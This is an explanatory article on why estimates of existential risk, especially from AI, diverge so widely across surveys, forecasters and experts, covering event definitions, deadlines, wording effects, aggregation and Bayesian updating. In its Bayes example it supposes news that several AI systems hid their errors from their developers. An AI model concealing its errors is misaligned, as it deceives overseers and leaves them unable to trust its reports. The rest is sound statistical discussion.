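# Why Estimates of Existential Risk Disagree: Priors, Reference Classes and Model Uncertainty

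## What do existential-risk probabilities claim, and how far apart are they?

An existential-risk estimate is the probability that a hazard, such as advanced AI, nuclear war or an engineered disease, will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, usually by a stated year. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers all publish such estimates, and some grant-makers use them to set funding priorities. Estimates for AI alone range from far below one in a million to well above one half. A person's estimate for AI is informally known as p(doom), short for "probability of doom", a term that Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the *Financial Times*, called "suddenly mainstream" in September 2026.

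### What counts as the event

Extinction means that no humans remain, but a forecasting question needs a threshold that someone could in principle check. In its large 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the definition and the results.

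Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains some of the best-known estimates, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if billions of people lived under it.

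The forecasting studies count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than one person in ten within five years. At today's population that is about 800 million deaths, more than any war or plague has caused, but it would still leave over seven billion survivors. A nuclear war could easily reach that threshold without being an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe may also involve no deaths at all, as in the case of the unshakeable tyranny.

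### What a credence is

When a car insurer gives a driver an 8% chance of making a claim in a year, it can check its records to see whether about eight in a hundred similar drivers did so. A probability of extinction can't be checked this way, because there is only one Earth to observe. It is therefore a credence, a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number. Someone with a credence of 10% in extinction by 2100 considers it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten, and ought to plan accordingly.

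Someone whose credences are consistent cannot give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, or a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100. But they can still give it almost any probability between zero and one.

Waiting to see who was right doesn't help much either. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of expert predictions, asks forecasters to tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Harford points out that waiting is a problem when the prediction is everyone's death. Survival would be weak evidence of who was right, because a forecaster who put the risk at 10% and one who put it at 1% both expected survival, with probabilities of 90% and 99%.

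Some public figures give a probability without claiming to have worked it out. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, a presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported his reply that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported that he also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but insisted that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

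Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's number as having no basis in science or research. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese column from October 2026, summarises Hinton's reply in an interview with the *Guardian*. He put the chance at 10 to 20% over the coming decades but said this was not a prediction. He wanted people to grasp that the risk was serious, as they would if told that a car had a 10% chance of overturning. On that account, only the order of magnitude of his estimate is meaningful. Huang is right that no dataset yields 10%, but the same is true of an estimate of zero.

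### Four terms, and a car

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from car insurance, where insurers can check their numbers. When a twenty-year-old applies for her first policy, the insurer has no record of her driving, so it looks at people it considers comparable, such as drivers under 25 in her town. That group is the reference class. If 8 in 100 of them claim in a year, the base rate, which is the frequency of the outcome within the class, is 8%. The insurer can also use 8% as its prior, the probability it assigns before taking in a given body of evidence, such as six months of data on how hard she brakes.

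She also belongs to the class of people who own her model of small car, and perhaps only 3% of them make a claim. The records don't determine which class is the right one to use.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the structure of the calculation is right. The insurer's formula assumes that a person is driving, so if the customer buys a car that drives itself, making the 8% more precise will not fix the formula. Parameter uncertainty is the milder problem of not knowing whether the rate is 8% or 9% when everyone accepts the formula. An insurer can discover either mistake from next year's claims, but a person estimating extinction has to choose a class, a prior and a model without any such data to check them against.

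### The headline numbers

Most of the older figures come from Hadshar's compilation, which draws mainly on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the tournament, 169 people made and debated forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. Others were domain experts, whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of a particular risk. The organisers left the question about engineered disease out of the main tournament because the institute's funders worried that discussing it could spread dangerous ideas. They put it to participants in a one-off survey afterwards.

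The newer figures are more scattered. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a response rate of 10% and stresses that the answers are judgements about an unprecedented risk, not based on measured frequencies.

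Also in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he was giving his personal view and rates the risk from current models as low.

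The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts a similar question, with 2050 as the deadline. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary of the results, identifies three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg as the most pessimistic. Harford reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts.

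Estimates from before 2023 carry the label "history": the people who made them had not yet seen ChatGPT, let alone the systems of 2026.

| Hazard | Who and when | Event | By | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Oxford conference survey, 2008 (history) | extinction | 2100 | 5% | Hadshar |
| AI | Ord, 2020 (history) | existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | Hadshar |
| AI | XPT superforecasters, median, 2022 (history) | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
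| AI | XPT AI experts, median, 2022 (history) | extinction | 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| AI | AI Impacts survey, median, December 2024 | extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI | Hubinger, September 2026 | death of all humans | 2036 | over 10% | CBS News |
| AI | Hinton, September 2026 | death of all humans | 2036 | 10% "not unreasonable" | NDTV Profit |
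| AI | Three of the 50 in *Svenska Dagbladet*, autumn 2026 | extinction or comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | 60–80% | Omni |
| AI | AIRO's AI forecasters, September 2026 | death of 10% of humanity | 2050 | under 5% | Harford |
| Nuclear war | Ord, 2020 (history) | existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% | Hadshar |
| Nuclear war | XPT superforecasters, median, 2022 (history) | extinction | 2100 | 0.074% | Hadshar |
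| Engineered disease | Ord, 2020 (history) | existential catastrophe | 2120 | 3.3% | Hadshar |
| Engineered disease | XPT superforecasters, median, survey after the 2022 tournament (history) | extinction | 2100 | 0.01% | Hadshar |

The three Chalmers professors gave the most extreme estimates in their survey, and Omni reports no median for comparison. Other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and still others thought too little is known to give any estimate. A table like this one leaves out people who decline to give a number, so it probably overstates the field's confidence.

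Ord and the superforecasters both gave figures for all three hazards. Their estimates for nuclear war are close, at 0.1% and 0.074% respectively, but Ord's estimate is 26 times higher for AI and 330 times higher for engineered disease. The events and dates they considered differ somewhat, but in the same way for each hazard, so this mismatch can hardly explain why the gap is small for nuclear war and large for the other two. General pessimism can't explain it either, because it would also raise Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

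Hadshar's remark that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks is roughly right for nuclear war and natural hazards such as asteroids, but wrong for AI and nuclear war. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at ten times the risk from natural hazards, and the superforecasters put it at about seventeen times. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at about five times.

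The choice of event can even reverse the ranking of two risks. The same superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by then.

Some authorities avoid numbers. In October 2026, a Lancet Commission on global threats to health placed nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, including the development of bioweapons, in its top category, for threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100 (Hindustan Times, *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*). The journal's editorial described the likelihood of both as low (Common Dreams, *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*). But "low" could describe either 0.074% or 3%, and a government would spend very differently on those two risks.

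### Why the scale has to be logarithmic

On a linear scale from 0 to 100%, the superforecasters' median probabilities of AI extinction, 0.38% by 2100 and 0.0001% by 2030, both look like zero, although the first is 3,800 times the second. Ord's figure for AI is 10%, and the Chalmers professors are somewhere above 50%. The only disagreement visible on this scale is therefore among people who are already worried.

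Yet one of those two "zeros" is 3,800 times the other. With eight billion people at stake, the smaller probability implies 8,000 expected deaths and the larger about 30 million. A logarithmic scale shows such differences because it gives every factor of ten, or order of magnitude, the same length, so the step from 0.001% to 0.01% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%.

High answers can dominate an ordinary average. If one person answers 1% and another answers one in a million, the average is about 0.5%, and the lower answer has almost no effect on it. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.01%, midway between the two answers in orders of magnitude. High answers also pulled up the mean in the AI Impacts survey, which was 18.3%, compared with a median of 10%.

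The logarithmic scale, however, understates differences between high probabilities. Credences of 50% and 99% are less than a third of an order of magnitude apart, but the chance of survival is fifty times greater at 50% than at 99%. Few published estimates are that high, so the distortion is tolerable for most purposes.

### How far apart the tournament's forecasters were

A median doesn't show how much people disagree. The institute also released the XPT's individual answers, and anyone can measure their spread by taking the base-ten logarithm of each one, so that 1% becomes −2 and one in a million becomes −6. The interquartile range, which is the distance between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranked list, is then in orders of magnitude. A range of 3 means the upper answer is a thousand times the lower one. The standard deviation of the logarithms is a second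 measure of spread.

Some participants answered exactly zero, which has no logarithm. An analyst can usually still compute the interquartile range, because it depends mainly on the order of the answers. To compute the standard deviation, the analyst has to drop the zeros and so probably understates the spread.

Among the 88 superforecasters, a group known for good judgement, the highest estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 11 orders of magnitude above the lowest nonzero estimate. That figure calls for some caution because it depends on one very low answer, and probably nobody can distinguish a belief of one in a billion from one in a trillion. But the interquartile range, which ignores such outliers, also spanned several orders of magnitude.

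The 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates that were higher and closer together. Nearly all were between one in a thousand and near-certainty, though two were far lower. Estimates from fifteen specialists in general existential risk were closer still, within one or two orders of magnitude of each other. This may not mean that greater knowledge leads to agreement, because fifteen is a small group and people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it.

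Superforecasters disagreed less about nuclear war than about AI. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 clustered loosely around one in a thousand, with one outlier at one in a trillion.

People disagreed more about the near future than the distant future. AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude. Part of this spread may come from lack of practice with tiny probabilities, since people rarely have to decide whether a nearly impossible event has a chance of one in a million or one in a billion. Part of it surely reflects real disagreement about how soon dangerous systems could arrive.

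The gaps between group medians show the same pattern on a smaller scale:

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

A sample of the general public gave median estimates of 0.001%, 1% and 2% for the same years, close to the experts' for the two later dates. The groups' estimates are closest for 2100, the only year most discussions compare. Even the 200-fold gap for 2030 is much smaller than the differences among individual superforecasters, so a forecaster's profession is a poor guide to their estimate.

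Participants in the tournament received the same background material, including earlier expert estimates where any existed, and argued in teams with money on offer for persuading one another, but hardly anyone changed their estimates. Differences in wording and date explain some of the spread in published figures, but everyone in the tournament answered the same questions with the same deadlines. That leaves differences in how people used the information: the prior they started from, the past events they treated as comparable, and the allowance they made for their model being wrong. Which of these choices cause the disagreement, and by how large a factor can each change an estimate?

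## How much of the gap comes from answering different questions?

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade alongside figures from two other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%. He gave no date in the interview the paper cites, so he could have in mind the next decade or the next millennium. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If he thinks regulation is very likely and would work, his overall estimate could be lower than Hubinger's.

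Asking the same people different versions of a question can show how much such details matter. A few studies have done this, or come close.

### The event

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about human extinction from any cause and about the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the results in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the question, with the experts' estimate six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice as high for the death of a tenth of humanity.

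Questions about AI risk often cover disempowerment as well as extinction, which makes the event considerably broader. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates four outcomes: a disaster from which humanity recovers, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, and extinction. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose any meaningful influence over their future and the means of regaining it. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and permanent disempowerment without any deaths at 15% can answer 1% to a survey about extinction alone and 16% to a survey that covers both.

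The term "catastrophe" is used even more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses qualified as catastrophic, while the forecasting tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The study's list of risks also included environmental harm and unemployment. The same expert could easily give 10% to the Delphi study's event and 0.1% to the tournament's, so the study's far higher estimates need not mean that its experts were more pessimistic.

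People also disagree about which deaths to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity from AI and from any cause. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 10% for AI and 15% for all causes together. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. If someone designs a virus with a chatbot's help, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another to engineered disease. Anyone who adds separate estimates for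 the two hazards may count those deaths twice.

### The date

If the risk were the same every year, 10% per decade would compound to 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 10% by 2100 would mean about 1.4% per decade. But the risk from AI is unlikely to be that steady. Someone who expects a single dangerous transition in the early 2030s might give 10% by 2036 and 12% for all time. Readers can convert an estimate from one deadline to another only if the forecaster also explains when she expects the danger.

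LEAP's organisers avoided this problem by asking for several dates. They also asked panellists to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. These are the median expert's probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the estimate by 25 if progress is slow and by 10 if it is rapid. The highest figure in the table is 125 times the lowest, although all six come from the same panel, survey and definition of catastrophe. Two newspapers could quote different figures from this survey and appear to have found AI experts with entirely different views. A long enough horizon can also hide a disagreement. In a later project that Karger describes, sceptics and worried forecasters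 nearly agreed about AI over a thousand years.

Estimates of risk by a given year depend partly on when powerful AI arrives, and experts' answers to that question also vary with its wording. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098, as Portfolio reports. The two descriptions differ, but a 56-year gap is strange, and the survey team admits that it cannot fully explain it. To estimate the risk by 2050, a forecaster might multiply the chance that powerful AI exists by then by the chance that it causes a catastrophe. The first number would be above 50% if she used the description about tasks and below 50% if she used the one about occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*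 (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects like this one among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

### The conditions

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate differs between these scenarios by a factor of five for 2050 and 2100, and by a factor of more than twelve for 2030.

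A forecaster has to weight the scenarios to get an unconditional estimate. Suppose she gives slow progress a 25% chance, rapid progress 25%, and anything in between 50%, and thinks the in-between cases carry a 5% risk by 2100. Her overall figure is then 0.25 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 5.5%. If an interviewer asks her to assume that AI will soon outperform everyone, she should answer 10%, even though her views haven't changed.

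The weights are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, gave the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030 as 23%. But the institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each scenario. A panellist could answer 23% for "rapid" and still think it almost impossible that a majority would choose it. After readers objected, the institute changed the wording in its report.

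What governments will do is another condition, and forecasters often leave it unstated. When the Delphi experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. LEAP's panellists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. A low overall estimate may therefore include a good deal of confidence in regulation. It would be circular to use that estimate as an argument against regulating, as a commenter pointed out beneath an article by the political writer Hanania, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

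### Wordings that ought not to matter

A different deadline or a wider event justifies a different answer, but AI Impacts has also found differences that are harder to defend. Its main question in 2023 was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers. Other researchers received the same question with a 100-year limit, or with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. AI Impacts also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst of five outcomes.

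AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a median of 5% for every version of the question except the one about losing control, where it was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so a consistent respondent can't think it more likely than all of them together. Perhaps the mention of losing control gave respondents a story they could picture.

The 100-year limit should have lowered the answers, if anything, but the median did not change. The researchers may have thought that a catastrophe would happen within a century or never, or they may have hardly noticed the date. LEAP's panellists, who gave figures for three dates, did distinguish between them.

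Another explanation for some of the doubling is that people prefer round numbers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. If slightly more than half of the answers are 10% or higher, the median is at least 10%, but if slightly fewer than half are, it can drop to 5% because few people write 7% or 8%.

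The same thing may have happened between surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey of December 2024. The median answer to the main question had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. A headline saying that AI researchers' fears had doubled in a year would be defensible, but it would describe the change poorly.

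### The form of the answer

Showing people the probabilities of rare events had the largest effect. The general public's median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 came from several hundred people Karger's team recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5%. After the team went back to the same people and showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, their median fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for all causes.

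One in 30 million is 600,000 times lower than 2%, and the participants had learned nothing new about AI in between. Perhaps they wrote 2% to mean "very unlikely", and then learned from the list how small probabilities can be. But the lower figure may be no better as an estimate. When the team removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant that the risk was as unlikely as anything on the list, without estimating its actual probability.

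Comparisons can improve an estimate when there is a fact to check it against. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was around one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000. The answer is about one in 50,000. This is one anecdote, and nobody can look up the answer for extinction. The public's apparent agreement with the experts disappeared when members of the public saw the list of comparisons. At the time of the interview, the institute had not yet tried the list on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knows whether their medians of 0.38% and 3% would have changed too.

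Verbal answers are no easier to compare than percentages, because people may describe the same probability differently. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying on a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about extinction from AI. Asked whether that meant zero, she said, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Somebody else might call 15% "somewhat likely" and be terrified. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That result shows widespread worry, but it can't be converted into a probability because respondents didn't give one.

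Some surveys ask respondents to choose a range instead of giving a number. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts and its collaborators asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, was broadly correct. The lowest option was "quite unlikely (0–20%)". On that scale, Toby Ord's 10% for an AI catastrophe and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction would be the same answer.

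The organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard also used ranges, for a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, against 5% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The format may have contributed to the difference, but so may the audience's choice to attend, the organisers' added condition that AI development goes "unimpeded", and the more than two years between the surveys. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Karger's experiment is much better evidence about format, because he questioned the same people twice and changed little except the list.

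### How to combine the answers

Even when forecasters answer the same question, the headline estimate depends on how their answers are combined. For example, five forecasts of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% have a mean of 12.2% but a median of 1%.

Analysts sometimes use the geometric mean of odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. To pool the five forecasts, multiply their odds together and take the fifth root:

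(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102

Converting back gives a probability of 0.0102/1.0102, or about 1.0%.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds, rather than of the probabilities, ensures that the pooled chances of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the five probabilities of catastrophe is 0.87%, and the geometric mean of the five probabilities of survival is 85%, for a total of only 86%.

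A change to a single forecast shows how differently the summaries behave:

| Summary | Original five | If 50% becomes 99% | If 0.01% becomes one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Someone who thinks that one of the five forecasters has the correct probability, but has no idea which, should use the mean. Her own probability of catastrophe is then 12.2%, and she should use that figure to calculate expected deaths. The drawback is that 10 of those 12.2 percentage points come from the most worried forecaster.

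A median describes the typical respondent, so it is a good way to report what a profession thinks, but it doesn't change when someone at either end becomes more extreme. Median probabilities also need not add up to 100%. In the 2016 survey, the medians for the five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They add up to 80%, although the five options were meant to cover every possibility.

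The geometric mean of odds is meant for combining estimates from people who each know something the others don't. If all five forecasters learn a fact that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the ordinary mean rise by only about half. But a single tiny estimate can greatly lower the pooled figure. If one forecaster moves from 0.01% to one in a billion, the figure falls tenfold, and if one answers zero, it becomes zero. Whether an analyst deletes the tournament's zeros or replaces them with some small number can change the result more than anything the forecasters argued about.

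Forecasts of dates need even more processing. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. The arrival dates used in many risk estimates therefore depend on the analyst's judgement as well as the researchers' answers.

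### What a standard question would leave unexplained

Standardising the question can move estimates further apart. Hubinger and LEAP's median expert both give 10%, but Hubinger's figure is for extinction by 2036, while LEAP's is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2036, the panel's median would presumably lie between its 1% for 2030 and its 5% for 2050. Extinction is less likely. The tournament's experts put it at 6% and the death of a tenth of humanity at 20%, and the same ratio would reduce LEAP's range to between 0.3% and 1.5%. This result is rough, because the ratio comes from older forecasts about all hazards together, but it still leaves Hubinger's estimate at least six times as high as the panel's.

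People also disagree when they answer the same question. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, according to figures that Hanania quotes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of disagreement across all the questions in LEAP's early waves. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half came from differences between experts answering the same question.

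The Prolific experiment makes it more plausible that difficulty with very small numbers explains some of the spread among the tournament's superforecasters. This is a much less plausible explanation for why some AI researchers answer 1% and others 25%, since most of them work with numbers of that size every day.

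## How can the same evidence leave two people a hundredfold apart?

An AI researcher who puts the risk at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 25% have probably read many of the same papers, and both may have reasoned correctly. Evidence justifies changing an estimate only by a certain amount, and the two may have started with very different estimates.

### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, gives that distance. It is simplest in terms of odds:

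odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Two people have just read that several AI systems hid their errors from their developers, and they agree that this news is ten times more probable if the claim is true.

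The first person's prior was 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 10 raises her odds to 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%. The second person's prior was 1 in 5, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 10 raises his odds to 10 to 4, which is a probability of 10/14, or about 71%. She still considers catastrophe a remote possibility and he now expects it, although they agree on how strong the evidence was.

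His odds were 250 times hers both before and after the news, because they both multiplied their odds by the same number. The ratio of their probabilities shrank from 200 to about 72, but only because a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how much his can rise.

The rule also shows how strong evidence must be to move someone from one credence to another. In the later project that Karger describes, the sceptics' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. These correspond to odds of about 0.0012 (0.0012/0.9988) and 0.25 (0.2/0.8). Moving someone from the first to the second would therefore take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.0012, or about 208.

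A single piece of evidence is rarely that strong. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of around 3, according to the philosopher William MacAskill in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Eight independent pieces of weaker evidence, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, would be enough, because their combined likelihood ratio is 2⁸, or 256. Eight essays that repeat one argument are not independent, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

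### What 200,000 years of survival can show

An insurer gets her prior from claims records. Nobody has records of human extinctions, but humans have survived for a long time, which would have been improbable if the extinction rate were high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to set an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, including undiscovered ones.

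They assume that the species faces the same small probability of extinction, μ, every year. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the calculation has three steps:

1. Choose how improbable the record of survival may be before rejecting a rate. For a very strict standard, take one in a million.
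2. Solve e^(−μ × 200,000) = 0.000001. Taking logarithms gives μ = 13.8/200,000, or about 0.000069 a year, which is roughly 1 in 14,000.
3. Repeat with a laxer standard of one in ten. This gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year.

An annual rate above 1 in 14,000 is therefore very unlikely, and one above 1 in 87,000 is unlikely. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.11%.

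The standards in the calculation are likelihood ratios. If the true rate were one in a hundred million, humans would almost certainly have survived this long. The record is therefore a million times more probable at that rate than at 1 in 14,000, and ten times more probable than at 1 in 87,000. A factor of a million would outweigh almost any prior, but a factor of ten wouldn't persuade someone who had strong independent reasons to believe the rate was 1 in 87,000, so even this calculation depends partly on a prior.

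The result also depends on whose survival counts. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the laxer limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found their limits consistent with other evidence, such as mammal extinction rates and the 18 mass extinctions of the past 541 million years. They also concluded that survivorship, the problem that only a species that survived can examine its own record, probably doesn't bias the result much.

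This shared evidence may be why Ord and the tournament's superforecasters roughly agree about natural hazards. Ord puts the risk at about 0.01% over a century, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.004% by 2100.

None of this limits the risk from new technology, because the calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI were absent for almost all of those 200,000 years. If a technology has existed for ten years, even an extinction rate of 20% a year would give humanity a 13.5% chance (e⁻²) of surviving this long, so that rate would pass the laxer standard.

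A new danger could easily exceed the limit on natural extinction risk, as a crude example shows. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the strictest limit on natural risk. Kennedy's estimate and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, but the 200,000-year record can't rule out either.

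The record still helps constrain estimates for dangers that are partly natural. Anyone who puts the annual chance of a natural disease ending humanity at 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, have made disease at least 14 times more dangerous to the species.

### Who has to prove what

Natural hazards pose perhaps a 0.1% existential risk per century, so an estimate of several per cent has to rest on something earlier humans never faced. Some people see this as a good reason to doubt such estimates, while others think it makes the historical record irrelevant.

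The doubters start from how slowly the world usually changes. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill called this the "outside view" and said that superforecasters tend to reason this way. On this view, living at the decisive moment would be a remarkable coincidence, because people could have been born at any time. Technological progress has also been steady for a century, so it is natural to expect it to stay steady.

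Extinction is also hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It would also have to defeat people's efforts to understand and stop it. On this view, survival is the default assumption and needs no evidence, while anyone who predicts extinction is making several bold claims and must support each one.

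The other side starts from what is new about the situation and asks how it would unfold. MacAskill's example of this "inside view" is the beginning of the Covid pandemic. In January and February 2020, a person who expected life to continue as usual was following a very long trend. A person who took the exponential growth in infections seriously was also following a trend, which implied that the first would break. When two trends conflict, "expect trends to continue" doesn't settle which should be the default. Anyone comparing the steady growth of the economy with the rapid growth of computing power used for AI has the same problem.

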